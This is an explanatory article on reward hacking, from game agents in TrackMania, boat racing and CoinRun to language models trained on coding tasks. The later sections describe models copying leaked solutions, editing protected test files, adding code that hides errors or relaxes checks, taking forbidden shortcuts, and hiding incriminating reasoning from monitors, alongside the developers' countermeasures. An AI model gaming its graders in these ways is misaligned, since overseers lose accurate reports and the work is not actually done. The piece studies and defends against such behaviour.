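The basic reward in TrackMania RL's *Configuration Guide* gives the agent 0.01 points per metre along the path and subtracts 0.0012 points per millisecond, or 0.06 per decision at 20 decisions a second. Two optional bonuses reward sliding. One is for speedslides, high-speed slides at an angle that helps the car gain speed. The other is meant to encourage neo-slides, but the code only checks whether the car is moving sideways at 2 metres per second or more.

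TrackMania RL's *Engineered rewards (speedslide, neoslide)* reports five runs. In every run that used bonuses, the bonuses applied from the first step and never changed. Three runs started from an agent already trained by imitation learning and then reinforcement learning.

| Starting agent | Speedslide and neo-slide bonus | Length of run | Best time | Test races finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | 495 min | 24.53 s (at 240 min) | 63% (at 240 min) |
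| Untrained | 0.01 and 0.01 | 242 min | 24.94 s | 68% |
| Trained | 0.01 and 0.01 | 222 min | 24.52 s | 77% |
| Trained | 0.05 and 0.01 | 217 min | 24.52 s | 86% |
| Trained | 0.1 and 0.1 | 231 min | no finish | 0% |

The first two runs differed only in the bonuses, so they give the clearest comparison. The agent with bonuses took 19 minutes to finish its first test race, compared with 8 for the agent without them. It reached a time of 24.94 seconds within an hour and then did not improve for three hours.

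A bonus of 0.01 per decision is as large as the reward for one more metre of progress. At 20 decisions a second, a continuous slide therefore earns as much as driving 20 metres per second (72 km/h) faster. The agent considers only the next seven seconds of rewards, and the time penalty over that period is the same however it drives, unless it reaches the finish. It can therefore gain from a slide that makes it considerably slower. This may be why it stopped improving, though TrackMania RL mentions over-sliding only as a possible cause.

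In the run with bonuses of 0.1, the agent didn't finish a single test race in almost four hours, although it had known how to finish before the bonuses were added. The bonuses may have discouraged it from finishing. A car moving sideways at 2 metres per second earns 0.1 points per decision and loses 0.06 to the clock, so it gains 0.04 even if it gets no closer to the finish. A car driving straight at 400 km/h covers about 5.6 metres per decision and gains about as many points as it loses. Crossing the finish line would stop the agent from earning more points, so an agent that can slide has a good reason not to finish. TrackMania RL doesn't describe what the car did instead.

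The two middle runs that started from a trained agent are harder to interpret. Both kept a best time of 24.52 seconds, but they inherited it from the starting agent, and a best time can't get worse. No run continued from the same agent without bonuses. Their typical driving can still be compared. With the larger speedslide bonus, the agent finished more often, but its average time across the finishes that TrackMania RL counts as near its best rose from 30.1 to 32.3 seconds. With the smaller bonus, that average fell from 29.6 to 25.6 seconds.

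Each row of the table is a single run, and times on A01 also vary with other settings. In TrackMania RL's *Experiment* on training schedules, two long runs with the same control settings but different schedule speeds reached 24.15 and 24.44 seconds. That 0.29-second gap is not much smaller than the 0.41 seconds between the first two rows. The bonuses clearly didn't help in those four hours, but one pair of runs isn't enough to establish that they caused the worse result.

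### Do the two findings conflict?

Yosh used a bonus to teach a specific move, then removed it. Rulka's main experiment instead rewarded sliding from the start of training, before the agent could finish a lap, and never removed the reward. In the invented numbers above, Rulka measured the effect of staying in the right-hand column. TrackMania RL suggests making the bonuses smaller, or starting them after two million frames, once the agent can drive, but neither suggestion includes removing them later.

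The two tracks also call for different skills. Neo-slides help in tight, slow corners, and Yosh's maze had many of them. A01 is a fast track. Hall of Dreams explains that the A01 world record needs two speedslides, both barely possible, because a speedslide gains no time below a speed of 400 and little just above it. An agent well below record pace may never be fast enough for a speedslide to save time.

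Even a fast agent may be unable to do the move properly. When Yosh trained an agent on A01 in 2025, it could not hold the best drift angle at 20 inputs a second, according to Dexerto's *YouTuber uses AI to shatter Trackmania's untouchable record*. Yosh added a helper program that set the angle automatically, and the best time fell from 23.75 to 23.72 seconds. Rulka's agents also normally make 20 decisions a second, and no bonus can teach an agent a movement that its controls are too coarse to make. However, two Rulka runs with 100 decisions a second never recorded a finish, although those runs also changed how much of the track ahead the agent saw.

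Rulka's fastest agent, however, did use sliding bonuses. TrackMania RL's *Experiment* with Linesight-style settings reports that it reached 24.15 seconds, compared with 24.51 for an agent without bonuses. The faster agent's bonuses came "mid-training", which sounds much closer to Yosh's method than the constant bonuses did, but TrackMania RL doesn't give their size or say when they ended. That agent also had a reward for gaining speed, a different network and a different exploration schedule, and it trained for almost 18 hours, compared with under 10. After the same number of training steps, it was still ahead, by 24.28 seconds to 24.51, so the extra hours don't explain the whole gap.

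That agent's results also show how much a four-hour comparison can miss. TrackMania RL's *Experiment* on a set of newer training methods records a best time of 24.53 seconds after 150 minutes and 24.16 after about 1,600. The newer methods were ahead after an hour but behind by the end. A temporary bonus could easily do the reverse, making the agent slower while the bonus is on and faster later, and a builder who stopped after four hours would reject it.

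The missing experiment would compare no bonus, a permanent bonus and a bonus that returns to zero halfway through training, with several runs of each on a track with tight corners. It would be easy to set up because Rulka's bonus settings can change with the number of frames played.

Hall of Dreams proposes teaching speedslides another way, by training the agent first on very fast tracks, where the technique is easier to discover, and then moving it to A01. This would leave the reward unchanged, so there would be no bonus to exploit or withdraw. Hall of Dreams has not tested the idea.

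### Shortcuts and a crooked road

Yosh called the 2023 agent "unbeatable" because Yosh could not beat it on any of its three training maps. Other players soon found shortcuts on all three. Trackmania requires a car to pass every checkpoint before the finish, but Yosh's maps had no checkpoints between the start and the finish, so a driver could leave the road and rejoin it anywhere.

Whether these shortcuts are exploits depends on the goal. A shortcut is better driving if the goal is the lowest time that the game will accept, and an agent that misses it has failed to find the best policy. But if the goal is to drive the winding road quickly, the shortcut avoids the task, and the task's designer would reject it. Yosh never had to choose between these goals because only people took the shortcuts. Trackmania players often keep separate rankings for runs with and without shortcuts. Linesight's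 agent drove Hockolicious, a much-contested map from 2008, in 54.06 seconds, which would have tied for 20th place among runs without shortcuts.

A reward based on a human's path can discourage shortcuts even if the builder never decided to rule them out. Rulka's default settings treat a car more than 90 metres from the path as off the track, and its agent looks only seven seconds ahead. To the agent, a shortcut that leaves the path for more than seven seconds looks like a pure loss, even if it would save ten seconds over the lap. Here the proxy keeps the agent on the road at the expense of lap time, the measured goal. A builder who wants shortcuts can record a new path that includes them, while one who doesn't can add checkpoints, which block them for both people and agents under any reward function.

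The professional commentator Wirtual raced Yosh's agent without shortcuts. On the simplest map, the agent's best time was 29.00 seconds, and Wirtual took more than ten hours to beat it with a 28.98. The next day, Linesight announced a time about half a second faster than either. Linesight has since beaten ten of twelve prestigious world records on the game's official tracks. Its runs are all tool-assisted, so they can't go on the official leaderboards.

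Yosh's work on A01 led to a less obvious kind of shortcut, a slightly misaligned joint in the road that can bounce the car into the downhill jump early. The human record had stood at 23.79 seconds for two years before a player called Rollin lowered it to 23.78 in August 2025. Yosh's agent beat both records on its own with 23.75. Yosh then trained it on each section of the track separately and used a brute-force search to look for oddities it had missed. The search found the joint, and with it the time fell to 23.64.

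By the test of what the designer would accept, the bounce is a discovery and needs no patch. Yosh wanted the fastest possible time on A01 as it exists, looked for oddities like this one, and was glad to find it. The bounce is still a bug, like the one that let Code Bullet's figure slide instead of walking, because the track's makers presumably never meant the joint to launch cars. It would need a patch if Yosh were using A01 to train an agent for other tracks, where the roads join properly and the trick would be useless.

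## Why does a closed exploit reopen somewhere else?

A patch targets an exploit the builder has seen, but the agent keeps training against the whole reward function. Dharna and colleagues recount a 2020 experiment in which two teams of agents played hide-and-seek with movable walls, boxes and ramps. The field had no edges at first, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers fenced the field and penalised agents for leaving it. The hiders then learned to build shelters, as the researchers had hoped, but both teams later exploited faults in the simulated physics. Seekers surfed into the shelters on top of boxes, and hiders got rid of the ramps by pushing them through the outer wall at a corner.

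### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Write J(π) for the average return of a policy π under some reward function. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy reward is hackable if changing the policy can increase the proxy reward while making performance on the real task worse. Otherwise, it is unhackable.

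In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the robot has no reason to clean the kitchen, but any change that earns it more reward leaves at least as many rooms clean, so this proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because the robot earns more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though fewer rooms end up clean.

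### A patch on three policies

Suppose the agent in the boat race could follow only three policies, with these invented values:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy before the patch | Proxy after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the race | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ram a rival for points | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Circle the targets | 0 | 30 | 3 |

Before the patch, the proxy reward ranks the three policies in exactly the wrong order, and the agent circles. The builder then stops the targets from reappearing, which cuts the proxy reward for circling to 3. The proxy now ranks two of the three pairs of policies correctly, but ramming still earns twice as much as finishing, so the agent switches to ramming. The true reward rises only from 0 to 1.

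The reward function always allowed ramming, but the agent didn't use it while circling earned more. Ramming therefore looks to the builder like a new exploit that the patch caused. A second patch that cuts the reward for ramming to 5 points would put all three policies in the right order.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A real agent has far more than three policies, and some of them involve chance. Suppose the boat decides at random before each race, finishing 20% of the time and circling otherwise. After both patches, this mixture earns 2 points of true reward and 4.4 of proxy reward, while ramming earns 1 and 5. The mixture is better at the real task but earns less proxy reward, so the proxy is hackable again.

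The builder could adjust the reward for ramming, but only one value works. Ramming's true reward is one tenth of the way from the worst policy (0) to the best (10). Its proxy reward must therefore be one tenth of the way from 3 to 10, which is 3.7. With any other value, the proxy ranks some mixture of finishing and circling incorrectly relative to ramming.

The same argument applies to every other policy. An unhackable proxy has to place each one at the same fraction of the distance between worst and best as the true reward does, so it ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward. The only exception is a reward function that gives every policy the same value, which an agent can't learn from.

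This version of the argument assumes that policies can choose a plan at the start and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that choose actions based only on the current state. Their proof uses visit counts, the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so it changes linearly with the counts. An agent that gives every action some probability can shift its counts slightly in any direction the game allows. Unless the two reward functions rise in the same direction, some small shift raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other.

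Potential-based shaping passes this test, because it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Most other shaping rewards fail it.

### What restricting the policies changes

Skalse and colleagues show that ignoring policies no trained agent would follow doesn't get rid of the bad pairs. Even among policies that earn nearly the maximum proxy reward, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them all correctly or treats them all alike. The same is true among policies that almost always choose the same action in a given state. This is because both sets still leave room for small policy changes in every direction.

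Other unhackable proxies do exist when only a finite list of policies is considered. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result by requiring that the visit counts of the listed policies not all lie on one straight line. In a forum summary, also titled *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a coauthor of the original paper doubts that the result is much use in practice, because the proof only changes the true reward very slightly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for just two policies, a trusted reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward. Switching from one to the other can't raise the repaired reward while lowering the true one.

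Builders restrict policies more crudely, by removing options. If the agent can't touch rival boats, it can't score points by ramming them, and the ramming row disappears from the table. With the first patch in place, only finishing, circling and random mixtures of the two remain. Both rewards rise as the boat finishes more often, so the proxy is unhackable on this smaller set of policies. A real game would still offer many other policies, and the proxy could rank some of them wrongly.

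Under the theorem, a proxy is hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if no training run would ever reach either one, so the theorem doesn't predict how often hacking will happen. In practice, how long a patch lasts depends on what changes afterwards, such as the level, the agent or the game.

### New seeds and levels

An agent can fail on a new level even when its reward function has no flaw to fix. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training.

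The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned to go right, which was the simpler rule. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

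An agent may hit the coin by accident, so a raw success rate can mislead. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The difference may only reflect greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Goal misgeneralisation can look like reward hacking on screen, but a hacking agent earns a lot of reward, while the CoinRun agent earns little on the new levels. Raising the coin's value to 100 would not help, because going for the coin and going to the end of the level would still earn the same during training. Varying the coin's position does help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

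Atari agents have a similar weakness. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues changed games in ways that should make them no harder for a person, such as stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross. Every type of agent they tested did worse overall across 17 games. In Pong, agents had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which normally follows the ball, and they played worse when the paddle stood still.

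A builder who tests a patch only on the training level can't see whether the exploit reopens somewhere else. An agent that stops farming might have learned to make progress, or only to avoid the one corner where farming earned reward. Testing it on a few levels where the object it farmed is in a different place would help to tell these apart. Repeating the training with new seeds is a separate check, because an exploit may appear in only some runs.

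### A stronger or longer-trained agent

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test of what happens when the agent improves and the reward stays the same. They used four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards, trained agents on each, and measured the true reward separately. Their main experiment scaled up the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

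The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies. In four of these, it fell suddenly when the network passed a certain size and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. One agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged the cars into the traffic, which slowed it slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road, so the more numerous cars on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed but left the cars on the slip road stuck.

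A builder watching the smaller agents would have had little warning of the reward hacking. In most cases the proxy and true rewards were also positively correlated, so a proxy can be hacked even when it tracks the real goal fairly well.

Training time mattered as well as network size. Pan and colleagues did not count either Riverraid proxy among the five harmful ones, but when they trained an agent for longer on the one that penalised jerky flying too little, its true reward rose at first and then fell. This result may be more relevant to hobbyists, who more often leave an agent running overnight than build a much larger network.

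*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model coding agents on building 30 programs, the largest of them an operating-system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked the same features in combination. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, but it never reached zero.

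This doesn't necessarily contradict Pan and colleagues, because the two studies measure different things. Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the faulty reward, while Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. The gap Zhao and colleagues measured also includes failures that aren't reward hacking, since a weak model may write features that work separately but break together. The gap also grew with program length, and for the worst tenth of runs it rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase. A stronger model on a much longer task may therefore have as large a gap as a weaker model on a short one.

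In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) likewise found that models that almost never took shortcuts on standard tasks took more of them on harder versions. But in the coding environment of *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), only models above a certain size hacked the reward.

These results fit together if greater ability improves both honest play and cheating. In an earlier example, an exploit paid 1 point every 10 steps and a level took 200 steps to finish, so the finishing bonus had to exceed 78 points. Suppose the builder sets it at 100:

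- If more training lets the agent repeat the exploit every 5 steps, the bonus has to exceed about 152, and farming becomes the best policy.
- If the agent also learns to finish in 100 steps, the bonus has to exceed only about 56, and finishing is best again.

The result depends on which skill improves faster. This is also why Sony's racing agent could tolerate a small collision penalty once it drove well.

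In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated patching during training. They trained a language model to write plans that scored well under simulated regulations, such as the rules for airline tickets or drug patents. Whenever the model found a loophole, the program added a written rule against it, and any later plan that broke the rule earned nothing. Over 100 rounds of training in five of these simulations, most scores peaked early, but the number of loopholes kept growing. Many of the new rules banned only the visible form of a trick, not its mechanism, so later plans used the same trick in wording that the rules allowed.

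Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties in the scoring by up to 20. This delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found. The set-up encouraged the model to replace old exploits with new ones, because old exploits earned nothing and beating its best score earned extra reward. The experiment also used another language model to simulate the consequences of each plan. Still, the result shows how a long series of narrow patches can fail even when each one blocks the case it was written for.

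### A different game

Most patches, like the coordinate reward in Pokémon Red, depend on the details of one game, so a builder can reuse only the idea.

Even the idea behind a fix may not be safe in a new setting, because hackability depends on the environment as well as the reward. Suppose the owner gives the cleaning robot 1 point for each room it cleans. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, this proxy is unhackable, since any two rooms together are worth at least as much as any one. If the third room is worth 3, the proxy is hackable, because the robot gets 2 points for cleaning the first two rooms, which are worth 2.5, but only 1 point for cleaning the third, which is worth more.

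Potential-based shaping is again an exception, since its guarantee holds in any game, but each game needs its own potential.

Training a model not to hack one task can sometimes reduce hacking on others, even when the reward code can't be reused. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a language model lost a fixed number of points whenever the training program detected a hack. Larger penalties also reduced hacking on two sets of programming problems outside the training task, from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. These tasks were related to the training task, and the program could check the true answer during training, which few game builders can do as easily. In language models, exploits can also spread from one task to another.

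### Four kinds of patch

The amateur patches differ in what they alter, and this affects how well they should hold up against a better agent:

| What the patch alters | Amateur example | What a better agent might still do |
|---|---|---|
| The size of a payoff | Less reward for score in Kung Fu | Repeat the exploit faster, or find another that pays more than finishing |
| Whether the payoff repeats | A high-water mark | Collect it once in the wrong place |
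| What the payoff measures | Map coordinates instead of new pixels | Exploit whatever the new measure leaves out |
| Whether the exploit is possible | Removing the Start button | Use a different exploit, or get round the barrier |

Changing the size of a reward should be the least reliable fix because the exploit remains available. The builder can check that finishing gives more reward than the known exploits at the agent's current speed, but can't check unknown ones. Re-weighting is more promising when the reward already measures the right things. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, only one of the four proxies with wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or covered only part of the environment. Nine proxies are too few to be conclusive, but the results suggest that a builder should check what the reward measures before adjusting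 its size.

Preventing an agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly should work much better over time. An agent that learns to pace ten times faster still can't get more reward than the high-water mark allows. The fix is weak when the agent can keep finding new things to collect, as Whidden's agent did by watching the water.

A new measure helps to the extent that it is closer to the goal. Whidden told Dharna and colleagues that raising the threshold for a "new" screen was enough to stop the agent from collecting reward from the animations. Dharna and colleagues warn that giving an agent a more abstract view of the game may only move the problem, since the agent could look for endless novelty in whatever it still observes. A stronger agent is more likely to find any remaining difference between the measure and the goal.

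A fix that makes an exploit impossible should work against an agent of any strength, provided the barrier has no holes. In a StarCraft experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, agents learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, which earned the agents reward. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over. If they had only added a penalty for crossing it, the agents could still have crossed whenever the easy win outweighed the penalty. The hide-and-seek ramps show the limit of this method, because a simulated wall depends on the simulator's physics to block agents. Removing one exploit also leaves the next-best one available, as with ramming in the boat race.

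The most durable fix is therefore to block the known exploit and cap any reward the agent could collect repeatedly. Re-weighting can then handle the smaller remaining differences.

### Does a patch need to last?

Most hobbyists want one agent to play one game. If it finishes the level after a patch, they may reasonably not care that a network 100 times larger would find another exploit. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even when the agent has almost no chance of discovering the better one. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also calls the definition too restrictive, and argues that reward hacking should mean that the true reward has fallen below some threshold. A builder can apply that standard directly, for example by requiring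 the boat to finish nine races out of ten.

This objection is sound once training has stopped. The policy no longer changes, so a stronger optimiser doesn't matter, and the remaining risk comes from new levels. But amateur projects seldom stop after one patch. Builders train for longer, switch algorithms or change the starting conditions, and each change can let the agent exploit an old fault. The healing reward in Pokémon Red, for example, looked mostly harmless until an agent started with Bulbasaur. A patch that was good enough for the last agent therefore needs to be tested again after such a change.

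## What do AI developers do when a language model games its reward?

Companies that train language models with reinforcement learning also have to patch their rewards, and two groups published detailed accounts of this in late 2026. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, trained two large models. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei trained smaller ones. Both groups trained mostly on software tasks.

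### How a grader trains a language model

A language model has already learned from a large amount of text before reinforcement learning starts, so it doesn't begin by acting at random, as an untrained game agent does. In a typical coding task, the model receives a description of a bug and the program's source code. It reads files, runs commands and edits the code over many turns, then submits its work. A grader scores the attempt. It may be a set of tests, a program that applies fixed rules, or a second language model that judges the work against a list of criteria.

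As in a game, training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Both teams have the model try each task several times and compare the attempts. Xiaomi uses 16 attempts and subtracts their average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of the 16 pass the tests and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25, so each pass counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. When all 16 pass or all 16 fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the developers discard those attempts.

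On most of these tasks, the model gets its reward once, at the end of the attempt. In one set of coding tasks that Zhang and colleagues built, an attempt earns 1 point if it passes every required test and nothing otherwise. Because the model can't collect the reward repeatedly, its exploits are ways to get the final grade without doing the work.

AI developers also have far more output to check than hobbyists do. One of Xiaomi's training steps uses about 25,000 attempts, each roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens (word fragments) long. A hobbyist can spot an exploit by watching a few replays, but nobody can read that much text, so Xiaomi uses other language models for much of the checking.

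### Finding the answer instead of writing it

Both groups describe copying a leaked solution in more detail than any other exploit. Many coding tasks come from real open-source projects whose maintainers fixed the bug long ago. Their fix may survive in the project's later history, in leftover build files, in an installed copy of the program, or on the internet. A model that finds the fix can pass the tests without working out the repair itself. Xiaomi rejects this because the tasks are there to train the model to work from the bug report and the code it was given, although a working programmer who looked up the published fix would probably be doing the job well.

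Zhang and colleagues measured how common this was in one early training run. On CodeWorld, their set of tasks that involve adding a feature to an existing program, the model used an existing copy of the solution in 12.33% of all attempts and in 42.84% of those that earned reward, so training was reinforcing the copying. These figures imply that at most 29% of attempts earned reward and at most 16% earned it without copying.

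The difficulty of the tasks may partly explain this. Before training, Zhang and colleagues had another model try each CodeWorld task eight times, and it failed every time on more than 80% of them. When honest attempts rarely earn a reward, even occasional copying can account for a large share of the rewarded attempts.

### Removing the leaks

Both groups responded by cleaning the tasks. Xiaomi removed build logs, old test outputs, compiled files and any caches that might reveal the solution. It deleted only the part of each project's history that came after the task's starting point. It also blocked network access to published fixes and told the model not to look for existing solutions. The developers had to keep the outside packages that the program needs, because the model could not rebuild it offline without them.

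Zhang and colleagues removed much the same things, along with duplicate copies of the source code. They also restored protected test files just before grading, so any edits the model made to those files during its attempt could no longer affect its grade.

This is environment hardening, so it does not protect against leaks that the developers missed. Zhang and colleagues do not report the rate of copying after the cleanup, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

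Other developers have taken similar steps. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) proposes moving the grader into a separate workspace and copying over only the files the model was supposed to produce, so the model cannot interfere with the tests or the software they depend on. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes a system that also checks the model's commands as it works and can stop one before it runs. Its developers base the blocking rules on hacks they have already seen. These rules may have the same weakness as the written rules that Liu and colleagues tested, which often banned one form of a trick but allowed another.

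### Searching for exploits before training

Xiaomi built a "hack agent", a language model whose task was to cheat, and ran it on the cleaned environments to find the remaining leaks before the model in training could. The hack agent first tried methods that the developers had seen in early experiments, then searched for new ones. The developers closed the leaks it found and ran the agent again.

The first search found many exploits that had not appeared during training and that the cleanup had missed, and later searches kept finding more. Xiaomi continued until the hack agent could not find a working exploit in any environment. For office tasks, in which the model works with documents and business software, the company also wrote fake solutions that looked correct without solving the task, to test whether the grader would accept them.

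Even if a hack agent finds no exploits, the model in training could find some if it becomes better at cheating than the hack agent. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* tested this problem. Weaker models searched for exploits and repaired the graders, and then stronger models that had not taken part tried to cheat. On three sets of tasks, the stronger models succeeded less often than they had before the repairs. This is evidence that a fix can hold against a more capable model, although the repairs did not rule out successful cheating.

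### Correcting the model first

Before reinforcement learning began, Xiaomi also tried to make the model less likely to cheat. Its developers collected cases of reward hacking from early experiments. For each case, they had the model reflect on its faulty reasoning, rewrite that step, and continue with the task as specified. The rewritten version kept the original mistake recognisable and made the correction explicit. They then added these examples to an earlier stage of training.

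Doing this early makes sense because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that occurs. If a model seldom tries to copy, the grader has few copies to reward by mistake. Xiaomi reports that the examples improved the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matched what the developers wanted, but gives no figure.

### Auditing and zero reward

During training, Xiaomi regularly checked the model's attempts for new exploits and used what it found to clean the environments further. A grading model also compared attempts at many of the coding tasks. When it confirmed that an attempt relied on a leaked or outside answer, the program set that attempt's reward to zero before calculating the group average.

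Suppose one of the four passes in the earlier example was a copy. If the developers set its reward to zero, the group average falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. The copy now counts as −0.19 instead of +0.75, and each honest pass counts as +0.81. The developers don't have to choose the size of a penalty, because they score a confirmed hack as a failure.

On very hard tasks, this method can stop encouraging copying without discouraging it. If all four passes were copies, every attempt in the group now has a reward of zero, so training has no difference in reward to learn from. *IQuest-Q1* leaves confirmed hacks out of training altogether, which has the same limitation on every task.

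The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% throughout the final training of both MiMo models. Even so, 2% of a full batch would be about 500 attempts per step, and the figure excludes any hacks that the grader missed. It is also not comparable with the 12.33% in CodeWorld, which came from different tasks before their cleanup. Xiaomi describes no training run that left out only one of the cleaning, the hack agent and the corrected examples, so it is unclear which of them kept the rate low.

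### When a small penalty failed

Zhang and colleagues had a separate problem with office tasks, which involved email, calendars and documents. The language model that graded them was too lenient about malformed tool calls, which are commands that the software can't read. One attempt earned full reward even though the software had rejected 90 calls in 144 turns. Two training steps later, all 256 office attempts used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward soon collapsed.

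A malformed call earns nothing by itself, so this was a grading fault more than an exploit. The repairs are still informative, because they test penalties of increasing severity on a language model. Each time, Zhang and colleagues went back to a saved version of the model, kept the earlier repairs and added another:

| Restarted from | Added repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Step 70 | Subtract 0.1 for each malformed call, but never go below zero | Performance worsened again at step 146 |
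| Step 130 | Halve the allowed output and cut the limit from 150 turns to 50 | Reward collapsed at step 187 |
| Step 170 | End the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call | Training remained stable to step 270 |

The first repair may have failed because the reward could not fall below zero. Ten errors can reduce an attempt's reward to zero, and another eighty then make no difference. If every attempt at a task has reached zero, training does not favor those with fewer errors.

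The last repair removes this problem because the attempt ends before errors can build up. It was stable for 100 steps, compared with 76 and 57 for the two repairs before it, but that difference is too small to rule out a later collapse.

The penalty is severe, and harsh penalties made training unstable in the Pokémon Red project by Mudireddy and Patibandla. But a language model, unlike an untrained agent, can already write a valid call, so it can avoid the penalty from the start.

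A later experiment suggests that the repair did not work under every training schedule. In the second stage of training, a malformed call still ended the attempt but carried a penalty of only 0.1 points. When each update used a single type of task, the model again had trouble with its tools, and the office reward fell to zero at step 25. The reward stayed stable when every update mixed all four types. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the mixing. Without it, they explain, several updates on other tasks could change how the model used its tools before it next trained on office work. They did not test whether the smaller penalty also contributed.

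### Checking what the tests measure

Tests can reward the wrong behaviour even if the model never sees a leaked answer. To look for such faults, Xiaomi had a model attempt each coding task four times. A second model audited the results, first working out what a correct solution required and then judging each attempt. If a solution passed the tests but seemed wrong, the tests probably missed something, and if it failed but seemed right, they were probably too strict. A hobbyist makes the same comparison by checking whether an agent with a high return is also finishing races.

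For some security tasks, Xiaomi changed what the reward measured. The model has to reproduce one particular bug, but a large program may crash in dozens of other ways, so a grader that accepted any crash would reward many wrong answers. Xiaomi's grader accepts a crash only if its type and location match the original bug report. Whidden switched from rewarding new pixels to rewarding new map coordinates for the same purpose.

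Passing the tests is also only a proxy for good code. On some tasks, Xiaomi multiplies the test result by one score for the quality of the solution and another for how the model worked. A solution that passes and scores 0.8 and 0.5 earns 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A solution that fails the tests earns zero, however tidy it is. Amateur builders usually add their rewards together, so a Trackmania car with a large enough sliding bonus can earn a high reward without finishing. Multiplication prevents that, though a model might still learn to write passing code that the grader scores too highly.

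Xiaomi treats length in a similar way. When enough attempts at a task succeed, it subtracts reward from successful attempts that are much longer than the others. It doesn't penalize failed attempts for length, so the model can't increase its reward by failing quickly, which a game agent can do under a time penalty.

On most of its other coding tasks, Xiaomi used the grading model mentioned above to rank the passing solutions and give more weight to the better ones. When Xiaomi trained the smaller MiMo model without this grader, attempts quickly became longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the pass rate was hard to improve further. With the grader, the pass rate kept rising through step 52 and attempts grew longer only slowly.

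Separate audits found that models trained without the grader increasingly added workarounds to pass the tests, such as code that hid errors or relaxed checks. Models trained with the grader tended to make smaller changes that stayed within the request. Xiaomi gives no count of these workarounds. The grader ranked solutions and also gave zero reward to confirmed hacks, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

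### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

OpenAI and Anthropic publish more about how their finished models behave than about the effect of each training measure. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits the better behaviour of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to several lines of work, ranging from changes to its earliest training to "more careful and consistent grading during reinforcement learning".

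In one test, OpenAI gave the models very hard or impossible security tasks and offered them a forbidden shortcut. With its usual safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried the shortcut in 56% of runs. Astra never tried it and still solved some of the tasks legitimately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

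These differences are large, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for the effect of better grading. Its system card, a safety report released with the model, also warns that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the results can show. Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor behind the flags relies partly on that reasoning, some of the fall in flags could come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect.

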